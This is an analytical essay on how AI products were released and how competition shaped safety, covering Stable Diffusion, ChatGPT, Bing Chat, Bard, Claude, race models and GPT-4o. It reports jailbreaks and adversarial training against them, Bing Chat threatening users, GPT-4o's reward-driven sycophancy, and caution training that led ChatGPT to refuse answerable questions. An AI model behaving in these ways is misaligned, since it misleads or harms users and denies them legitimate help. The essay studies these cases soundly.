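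Stability AI published the weights itself later that month. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence that permits commercial use and makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The software included a safety classifier that removed some unwanted images, but users could adjust it or switch it off. The leak shortened Stability AI's planned preparation only slightly, because the intended public release would have given the same people the weights within days or weeks. Neither the leak nor the release could be undone, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can deter many casual abusers by removing a model.

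The main evidence that Stable Diffusion led OpenAI to open DALL·E 2 sooner is timing. OpenAI allowed face uploads about four weeks after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, and dropped the waiting list nine days after that. By then, anyone could edit a stranger's face with Stable Diffusion, so OpenAI's ban protected fewer people and gave ordinary customers a reason to leave. In July, OpenAI had not publicly committed to full access, so it could have changed its plans in August.

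But OpenAI had already taken its largest step on 20 July, when it started inviting a million people, about three weeks before Stability AI gave its model to researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* had earlier reported that a larger rollout was due that summer. Once DALL·E had 1.5 million users, removing the waiting list was a fairly small change. In its September announcement, OpenAI attributed the change to stronger filters and new detection methods and did not mention competitors. If rivals did influence the July expansion, the candidates include both Stable Diffusion and a developer's miniature version of DALL·E, which had spread widely in June, according to Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022).

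Stable Diffusion may have brought the last steps forward by some weeks, but there is no direct evidence that it did. A few months later, Solaiman still thought it unclear whether more open releases would push closed developers to change their approach.

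## ChatGPT: a research preview opened to everyone

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after dropping the waiting list for DALL·E 2. ChatGPT is a chatbot. A user types a message, the model replies, and the user can then ask a follow-up question or point out a mistake. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said ChatGPT would be free during the "research preview" and the company wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on Twitter as an "early demo" that still had a lot of limitations, in a thread that Willison (2025) reproduces.

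### The decision to release it

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 tool that could search the internet and write answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team connected a similar conversational interface to GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. They considered narrowing it to a tool for meetings, writing or coding, but John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for keeping it general. About 50 friends and relatives tried the prototype. Liam Fedus, one of the developers, recalled that only about 10% used it every day, although two used it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

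Most people at OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." The day before the launch, he predicted "No more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a *New York Times* story summarised by Business Insider. The Verge reports that most staff guesses of how many people would use it ranged from 10,000 to 50,000, and that colleagues thought a suggestion of a million was wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000.

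OpenAI's executives were not sure they should release ChatGPT at all. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*, Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that they had spent a whole meeting on the question. GPT-4 was already in development, and some staff wanted to wait for it or at least launch something more polished. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim say that Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release. Altman agreed, and both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. The team then had two weeks to finish.

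The people involved usually said the preview's main purpose was to gather feedback. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of them for MIT Technology Review. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that OpenAI saw the preview partly as a taste of a more polished version and, more importantly, as a way to fix flaws with the public's help. Consistent with this, OpenAI let users report bad answers from within the chat window and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

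The evidence that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of its rivals is less direct. The Verge cites a *New York Times* report that some team members worried that competitors would release chatbots first. According to Forbes, OpenAI shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on specialised alternatives, then reversed course in November, after the alternatives failed to catch on internally and while Stable Diffusion and similar tools were drawing attention to AI. But the passage attributes to Brockman only the remarks about ChatGPT's usefulness, so the explanation for the reversal may be the reporters' own. Business Insider, summarising the same interview, says only that OpenAI had put ChatGPT aside around the time Stable Diffusion took off.

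A wish for feedback doesn't explain why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did, because the company could have collected feedback from a few thousand people on a waiting list, as it had with DALL·E 2, or waited for GPT-4. Fear of a rival would explain the hurry, and so would a belief that the public should try the technology soon. People involved in the release have given the second explanation under their own names but not the first, which a company would be less willing to admit.

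### Who knew about the launch

The Atlantic reports that many employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI" had tried to break the model beforehand. Both accounts could be true if staff tested the model without knowing when it would go public, though Leike was probably speaking loosely.

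OpenAI's directors may not have known either. At the time, the board of a non-profit controlled the for-profit company that built ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a board member until November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that "the board was not informed in advance" and had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", the South China Morning Post reported. According to Fortune (2024), she gave this as an example of how Altman had withheld information from the board for years.

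Bret Taylor, who by then chaired OpenAI's board, replied for the company that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. He added that an independent review had found that the earlier board did not dismiss Altman over product safety, PYMNTS reported. Neither remark addresses whether the directors knew about ChatGPT in advance. Toner left the board after it tried and failed to remove Altman, so she is not a neutral source, but her account fits what others have said about how quiet the launch was.

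Executives may have seen no need to consult the board because they thought they were publishing a modest demonstration of an existing model. If so, their low expectations weakened oversight of the release as well as preparation for it.

### A familiar model in a new form

ChatGPT used mostly existing technology. OpenAI made the chatbot by fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned from these. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies, then adjusted the chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones. OpenAI had already used this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for InstructGPT.

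Leike said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. Schulman said that ChatGPT's technical abilities, measured by standard benchmarks, were similar to those of the earlier models, but that it was easier to use and better at working out what people wanted. The earlier models were products for software developers, while anyone could talk to ChatGPT on a website without writing code, paying or waiting for an invitation.

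ChatGPT was the least staged of OpenAI's major releases up to then. The company had spread its earlier releases over many months, but it took ChatGPT from a private test to open sign-up in a single step. The private test included friends and relatives, some trusted users and outside red-teamers, but OpenAI had no limited public stage in which to study how a smaller group of strangers used ChatGPT before opening it to everyone.

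OpenAI called the launch "the latest step" in its iterative deployment of AI systems. That description is reasonable for the series of models, because OpenAI used lessons from GPT-3 and its coding model Codex to design ChatGPT's safeguards. ChatGPT also had fewer capabilities than the version of GPT-4 in development, which could browse the web and run code. But within this release, OpenAI did not limit who could join or plan a pause to learn from early use. The only limit on the number of users was accidental, because the servers crashed within hours and for weeks afterward often turned users away.

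OpenAI justified opening ChatGPT to everyone by comparing it with models that were already available. Agarwal said the team did not see the model as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and "safe enough". Testers had found some unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced them too. Schulman said OpenAI's "limited evaluations" suggested ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than other models.

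The argument is sound about the model, but it doesn't account for the change in users. The API's customers were largely developers, and OpenAI had reviewed many of their products before launch. They could check the output and decide what to show to the public. A schoolchild asking ChatGPT about history saw answers that no developer had checked, so OpenAI could learn little from the API about how often people would believe a false answer.

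### Counting the first users

ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, according to a tweet by Brockman. This is the company's own count, and it probably includes many people who signed up out of curiosity and never came back. It is still at least ten times the highest guess in the betting pool.

Later estimates of ChatGPT's user numbers differ widely. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites "some estimates" that it had 100 million users in January, which would have made it the fastest-growing internet service ever. Forbes' *THE A.I. ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW*, from about the same time, gives the magazine's own estimate of just over 5 million. The Verge later put the total after two months at more than 30 million.

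Part of the gap may exist because one estimate is of registered accounts and the other is of monthly visitors. The 100-million figure became the best known, but it is an outside estimate, so "tens of millions" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Even Forbes' figure exceeds the 3 million users that DALL·E had reached in November, seven months after its preview began.

### What the first months taught

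In its launch post, OpenAI listed as ChatGPT's first limitation that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. The ideal answers written by trainers reflected what the trainers knew, so the model could learn to answer confidently even when it lacked that knowledge.

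OpenAI learned from public use who would be affected by ChatGPT's made-up answers. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge in 2024 that early adopters were comfortable double-checking its answers, but that most people were not engineers and should be able to rely on it like any other tool, which they still could not do. By then, people were citing made-up information from ChatGPT in court filings.

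Jailbreaks were also familiar, and users soon found many of them. OpenAI responded with adversarial training, in which one chatbot writes text meant to make another break its rules. It added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data so that the model might learn to ignore them. Leike expected this to make jailbreaking much harder but did not know whether the problem would ever go away entirely.

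In its launch post, OpenAI said it particularly wanted to hear about harmful answers in ordinary, non-adversarial use. But when Agarwal and her colleagues reviewed the worst examples from the first weeks, many were jailbreaks that required convoluted prompts. Some had gone viral on Twitter, where shocking screenshots spread much further than slightly wrong answers. A developer therefore gets a lot of feedback from a public preview, but the harms reported are not a representative sample.

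People also used ChatGPT in ways the team had not planned for, getting it to write songs about God's love for rapist priests and malware for stealing credit card numbers. Many schools banned it because they feared cheating. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and said that better choices in collecting the training data might have reduced the problem. Within weeks, OpenAI released updates that responded to complaints, including some about the length of the answers.

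Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had turned many issues the company "knew existed" into critical ones. OpenAI learned more about which known faults mattered most when millions of people encountered them than about new kinds of fault. It also learned that there was huge demand for a chatbot, which its own small test had barely suggested. In March 2023, Leike still could not explain why ChatGPT had become so popular, and OpenAI did not publish systematic research on how people used it until much later.

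### Why Galactica failed and ChatGPT did not

Meta withdrew its Galactica demo shortly before ChatGPT's launch because, according to The Verge, the model had generated false research. ChatGPT also invented things, and the members of OpenAI's team who wanted to wait had other companies' failed chatbots in mind. OpenAI released it anyway and kept it online despite immediate criticism of its accuracy and bias.

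Part of the explanation is probably that people expected different things from each system. Invented research is worse than useless to someone who needs a real source, but a user who wants a poem or a recipe loses little if ChatGPT gets a fact wrong. Agarwal made a similar point about Google and Microsoft, saying that a single factual error in a chatbot became a big issue because the companies run search engines, whereas people wanted something different from a "playful chatbot". Schulman had insisted that ChatGPT be broad, so someone who found it unreliable for one task could still enjoy it for another.

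The conversational format may also have helped. Users could challenge a reply and ask for another, which made some errors easier to forgive, but only if the user noticed them. OpenAI had also listed ChatGPT's faults prominently at launch, so critics who found false answers were confirming what the company had already warned about.

The companies also had different amounts to lose. Heaven notes that technology giants had multibillion-dollar reputations to protect. OpenAI was much less well known to the public, and its staff had expected either indifference or contempt. By the end of its third day, ChatGPT was also attracting users fast enough to give OpenAI a strong reason to keep it running. Comparing the two launches directly cannot separate these causes, but the causes suggest that the reaction to a preview depends heavily on its purpose and owner, so a developer cannot treat a mild reaction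 as evidence that the model is accurate.

### From preview to product

OpenAI introduced a paid version, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023, nine weeks after the launch. It cost $20 a month, and the company kept a limited free version. By early March, OpenAI was also offering ChatGPT to developers through its API. It had agreed a deal with Microsoft, reportedly worth $10 billion, to put its technology into Office and the Bing search engine.

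By the time of Heaven's article, OpenAI was charging subscribers for ChatGPT, though its makers still described it as unfinished. Agarwal said in the article that "ChatGPT is a product now that we have the API", but Leike said that OpenAI had to make clear that it was "not a finished product".

To keep ChatGPT running as its popularity grew, OpenAI quietly moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training, and long-term work on models such as GPT-4 got lower priority, Forbes reported. Employees also drew opposite conclusions from ChatGPT's success, according to the journalist Karen Hao, who co-wrote The Atlantic's article after interviews with ten current and former employees and spoke to Hendrix (2023) for *The Saga at OpenAI*. Those who wanted to build products took it as proof of commercial demand and pushed for more launches. Those who feared that AI could threaten humanity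 saw millions of people using ChatGPT in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that OpenAI should slow down. Hao traces the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 to this division, but says nobody outside knew exactly why the board acted.

### Italy's order and the annulled fine

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT caused a data breach. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, which took ChatGPT offline there.

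On 11 April the Garante suspended its ban on condition that OpenAI make several changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy and its opt-out form for user content more visible. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI also offered people across the EU a new form for refusing the use of their data in training. One national regulator had therefore obtained changes for the whole EU in about a month, four months after ChatGPT launched without any regulator's involvement.

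In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The regulator found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, had not shown that it identified a legal basis for using personal data before it started training, and had told people too little about how it used their data. It also objected to the lack of age checks and said that OpenAI had not carried out a publicity campaign required in April 2023.

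The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It relied on the "one-stop shop" rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which makes the regulator in a company's main European location responsible for cross-border cases (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so each country's regulator could act, but on 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. The Italian case had begun only weeks earlier, and the court held that the Garante should have passed it to Ireland.

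The Garante had sent the Irish regulator its files on continuing violations. It argued that the transfer rule applied only to those, and that the violations it punished were already complete by that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. In a 2019 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, had said that such questions "mainly" concern continuing violations, and the judge reasoned that "mainly" does not exclude completed ones.

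The fine has therefore lapsed unless a higher court restores it, but the ruling does not clear OpenAI of the alleged violations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data or should have reported the breach.

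OpenAI had told the court that it released ChatGPT as a research preview to collect feedback, and one of its grounds was that the GDPR did not apply to it from the launch date. The Regulation covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, whether or not those people pay, so free access would have been a weak defence. But the judge also expressly left open how to decide when a company is offering services to people in the EU, a question that matters for any free preview.

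## Bing Chat, Bard and Claude: how rivals responded to ChatGPT

Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had each opened a chatbot to outside users. All three were already working on conversational systems, so ChatGPT may have changed when they released their chatbots more than what they built. The hurry alone does not show that the products were less safe, because a company can test a system thoroughly or poorly whether it releases it early or late.

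### Bing Chat and the limit on long conversations

Microsoft announced Bing Chat in February 2023. It combined an OpenAI model with the Bing search engine. People had to join a waiting list to use it, so Bing Chat had a limited public stage, which OpenAI had skipped with ChatGPT.

In long conversations with some early users, Bing Chat insulted people, made threats and told one journalist that it loved him. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Within days, Microsoft limited how many messages a user could send in one conversation. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead it to respond in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft then raised the limit in steps.

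This is a good example of correcting a product while people are using it, although the limit mostly kept users away from the conditions in which the chatbot misbehaved and cut off people who were having long, harmless conversations. The public may not have been the first to discover the fault. Microsoft had tried earlier versions in a few countries, including India, and a complaint posted on its support forum before the launch appears to describe a rude chatbot with the same name. If the complaint was genuine, the company had been warned before the launch and acted because of public attention.

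### Google's change of pace

Google had a conversational model called LaMDA well before ChatGPT, but let the public try it only in narrow demonstrations. After ChatGPT's success, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and press accounts of internal plans described the company as ready to accept more risk in releasing AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft presented Bing Chat. Bard's promotional material contained a factual error about a space telescope, and the share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply.

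Google opened Bard to users in March 2023 and called it an "experiment". Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who had tested Bard thought its answers were poor and sometimes dangerous, and that some had asked the company not to launch it. Google said responsible AI remained a priority.

Google's response is the clearest sign that ChatGPT changed a competitor's behaviour. Google had a usable model and a cautious policy, and it relaxed the policy soon after ChatGPT took off. Its reported increase in risk tolerance is stronger evidence than Bard's launch date, because it concerns the standard a product had to meet. But this evidence comes from leaks and unhappy employees, who saw only part of the decision. Their objections can't show whether Bard did more harm than it would have after another six months of work.

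### Claude's delayed release

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic. Amodei, its chief executive, has said that Anthropic had Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the company chose to wait and released Claude in March 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said that waiting had clearly hurt its business because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI.

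The best-known interpretation of the delay comes from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. Its main concept is the costly signal, a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender fails to follow through.

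CSET distinguishes four ways to create such a cost. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building a testing facility. It can take on instalment costs, which it pays later and over time, such as ongoing verification of its systems. Or it can accept costs it may later recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

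The paper classes the delay of Claude's release as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper argues that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

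The delay probably cost Anthropic something, but it is an ambiguous signal. Few people outside the industry knew in 2022 that Anthropic had a chatbot to hold back, so few could have noticed the delay. The cost also looks larger in hindsight. OpenAI's own staff expected little from ChatGPT, so Anthropic could hardly have known it was giving up the lead in a huge consumer market. A company might also wait because its product isn't ready or because it would rather sell to businesses. CSET cautions that not all signals are intentional and that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments.

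The delay also does not fit the definition of a costly signal very neatly. Such a signal binds the sender because backing down is expensive, but Anthropic gave up revenue while it waited and could start earning money once it released Claude. It held Claude back only until a competitor had released a chatbot, which may have avoided starting a race but did nothing to slow one that had begun. Reported worries at OpenAI about rival chatbots suggest that an unreleased model can still put pressure on competitors if they suspect it exists.

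Anthropic's later behaviour makes the signal an even weaker guide to its intentions. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of company statements and actions compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts a commitment not to advance state-of-the-art capabilities with Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the company said the model "raises the industry bar for intelligence". ControlAI chose its examples to embarrass the companies, but the boast is Anthropic's own, and it is hard to reconcile with a policy of following others to market.

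The paper had consequences at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was then a director. The Decoder, summarising reporting by *The New Yorker*, says that Altman confronted her over the paper and then spoke to other directors one by one about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. According to Fortune, Toner has said that the conflict reached a crisis after the paper appeared, though the board already distrusted Altman.

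### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how competition between several teams to build the first very powerful AI could lead them to neglect safety. It appeared nearly a decade before companies competed over chatbots.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer.

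Only the winner's safety affects what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the maximum capability *µ* as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When *µ* is high, talent and resources mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. Teams take no precautions when *µ* is close to zero, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on skipping them.

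Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They first assume that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and lowering its safety makes that win more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). If that figure is 1 or more, the equilibrium is complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of rivals or the enmity between them grows.

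If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins. Its safety level can equal its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

### A race between two teams

In an invented example, two teams, Ash and Birch, have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. *µ* is 1 and enmity is 0.5, which means each team considers the other's success half as good as its own. Ash's lead of 0.3 divided by the enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.6. Ash wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

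Ash can't raise its safety level above 0.6 without giving Birch a reason to compete. At 0.6, Ash scores 0.3, and Birch would have to cut its own safety to below 0.3 to beat it. Winning would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to Birch, which can get 0.3 by letting Ash win. If Ash raised its safety to 0.8, its score would fall to 0.1, and Birch could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Birch's expected value would then be about 0.5, compared with 0.4 (80% of 0.5) if it let Ash win.

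The chance of disaster rises as the teams get closer in capability. If Birch's capability were 0.8, Ash's lead would shrink to 0.1, its safety would drop to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, Ash could take every precaution.

The next table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to average over all the capabilities the teams might have, again with *µ* = 1.

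| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Three teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In every case compared, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and one that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information.

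An extra team sometimes makes disaster less likely. When teams know only their own capability and *µ* is 5 instead of 1, adding a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.6%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against two others than against one.

The teams also harm themselves by racing. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, each has an even chance of getting the full prize or half of it, so before the race it expects a value of 0.75 times the average level of safety. That is 0.75 if both take every precaution, but about 0.44 if they know each other's capabilities and race. Both would be better off if they agreed to be careful, provided each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

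### Where product releases differ

Parts of the model fit the chatbot launches of 2023. A company can save time by testing less, it may care a great deal about which company succeeds, and only a few firms can build a leading AI system. Google's reported behaviour also fits the idea that companies are less cautious when a strong rival is close behind.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to their own position in the race, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This might describe Google after ChatGPT, although people playing a simplified game have no safety staff, regulators or reputation to consider.

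The model's assumption of a single prize fits much less well. ChatGPT's launch gave OpenAI a huge early lead in users, but the competition continued. Axios (2025) reported in December 2025 that Altman, under pressure from investors, users and Google, had declared a "code red surge" to improve ChatGPT. A company that falls behind can release a better product later, so a delay of a few months does less harm than it would in the model.

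The model's disaster also differs in that it destroys everything of value for every team, whereas an insulting chatbot mainly harms its users and its maker. *To regulate or not* (2019) comes closer, describing a race of many rounds in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that customers find out when a developer cuts corners on safety. Developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer gets nothing if it is exposed. If cutting corners makes a company one and a half times as fast as its careful rival, it takes 60% of the market instead of 50%. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the final prize, cutting corners then pays only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. The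 fall in Alphabet's share price after Bard's error was roughly this kind of punishment, but investors were reacting to a visible mistake, and skipped tests would be much harder for them to see.

Companies can also correct a product after release, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat, whereas the teams modelled in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once. The ability to make corrections favours early release when the likely faults are small and reversible, but it does not help if the first serious failure is already a disaster.

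Developers know less about each other than the full-information case assumes, because they can study a rival's released products but don't know which models it has kept for itself. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that learning about rivals can either raise or lower the danger. Teams compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but may start cutting corners when they discover they are close. The table hints at this, since at an enmity of 0.5 the teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

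Unreleased models also affect agreements between firms to limit their pace of development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies such agreements, which some developers proposed in 2026, and includes a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. This complicates the praise for Anthropic's delay. Holding back a release spares the public an early product, but if development continues, competitors don't know how far ahead the company is.

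Later theorists have kept the central mechanism, that competition leads firms to underinvest in safety, and tried to measure it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats that mechanism as familiar and separates three motives for racing: impatience, disregard for the risk a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. The distinction is useful for policy because making rivals friendlier would have little effect on a firm that races only because it is impatient.

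### How speed can reduce safety

Most of the evidence from 2023 shows that companies released chatbots sooner than they had planned, or at least sooner than their earlier caution suggested. Showing that competition reduced safety would require evidence that a company ran fewer tests, lowered its standards or caused more harm than it otherwise would have. Google's reported tolerance for risk and the staff objections are incomplete evidence of this kind, but Microsoft's quick launch alone is not evidence of reduced safety.

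*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that speed can reduce safety even if nobody skips a test. It uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's capabilities stay within the range the developer knows how to handle. The developer must evaluate risk well enough to tell where that limit is, and be willing to hold back when the AI gets close to it. A race makes holding back harder. It also gives researchers less time at each level of capability to learn how to make AI systems safe before stronger ones arrive.

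The argument applies to the pace of development, which a product launch affects only indirectly. ChatGPT used mostly existing technology, so its release did not immediately make AI more capable, but it probably sped up later work by attracting money and competitors. However, an early release also gives safety researchers something to study, which could offset part of the time they lose.

### Safety reports that arrive after the product

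By 2025, developers commonly published a model card or system card with a major release, and a late one became a visible sign of haste. OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan before publishing the system card. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model before publishing the model card.

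Google said it had already tested and red-teamed the model and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. It presented experimental releases as a way to get feedback before then. According to OpenAI's system card for deep research, the company did its safety testing before giving the first subscribers access.

Both replies could be true, since a late report does not prove that the tests were late or poor. But users and outside researchers lost the chance to check the developer's work while people were already using the system. A company that finds a problem after release also has a commercial reason to play it down, because withdrawing a popular product is more embarrassing than delaying a launch.

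The label "experimental" is a weak reason for the delay, because a system's risks depend on what it can do and who can use it, and the label changes neither. If anything, outsiders have more reason to want the test results when a system is unfinished. Delayed reports also make it less likely that anyone will catch a careless developer, and in the 2020 model the chance of being caught is the main thing that makes cutting corners unprofitable.

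### The week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told Amodei that without the right safeguards people might be able to use the model to help create biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

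Anthropic's safety policy set a capability threshold for help with biological weapons. At AI Safety Level 2, a model might give instructions for such a weapon, but they would be unreliable or no more detailed than what a search engine could find. At Level 3, it could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. A Level 3 model needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. Until that was ready, Anthropic would have to take interim measures, such as weakening the model, blocking some answers or not releasing it.

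Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, where they worked from a hotel room with biosecurity experts from the consulting company Gryphon Scientific. Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours to keep to the schedule, but Amodei says he told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." They took almost a week and concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. Anthropic released it a little late.

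Anthropic delayed a release to do more testing despite heavy pressure, which is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument. The written threshold probably helped, since it gave the staff a specific question to answer and committed the company to act on a bad result. But the delay was short and the testers cleared the model, so the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have given up months of revenue if the model had failed. Much of the account also comes from Amodei, who had good reason to present the decision favorably.

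The timing is more worrying, because a question about biological weapons came up days before the launch, and the people best placed to answer it at first proposed to do so without sleeping. Amodei called even the brief delay "painful" because of the competition. He told Bloomberg Businessweek, "You can't really fight the market head-on", but said Anthropic could start a "race to the top" by showing other developers how to build powerful AI safely. Matthew Yglesias, a writer whom Amodei has consulted on his essays, said in the same article that the company was acting in good faith, but doubted that this changed the structure of the competition.

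## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what tests miss and users reveal

Two months after Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for extra safety tests, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively, agreed with them too readily and encouraged their doubts and anger, a pattern AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had expected users to find the change fairly subtle. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting the rollout.

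ChatGPT was by then an established product, not a research preview, but OpenAI still released the update in two steps, first to a small number of users and then to everyone. The first step was meant to catch bad updates, but its results made this one look good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how this happened.

### How OpenAI trained and checked the update

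OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models partly through reinforcement learning. It scores the models' answers with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal strongly affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is the most likely cause, but this has not been proven.

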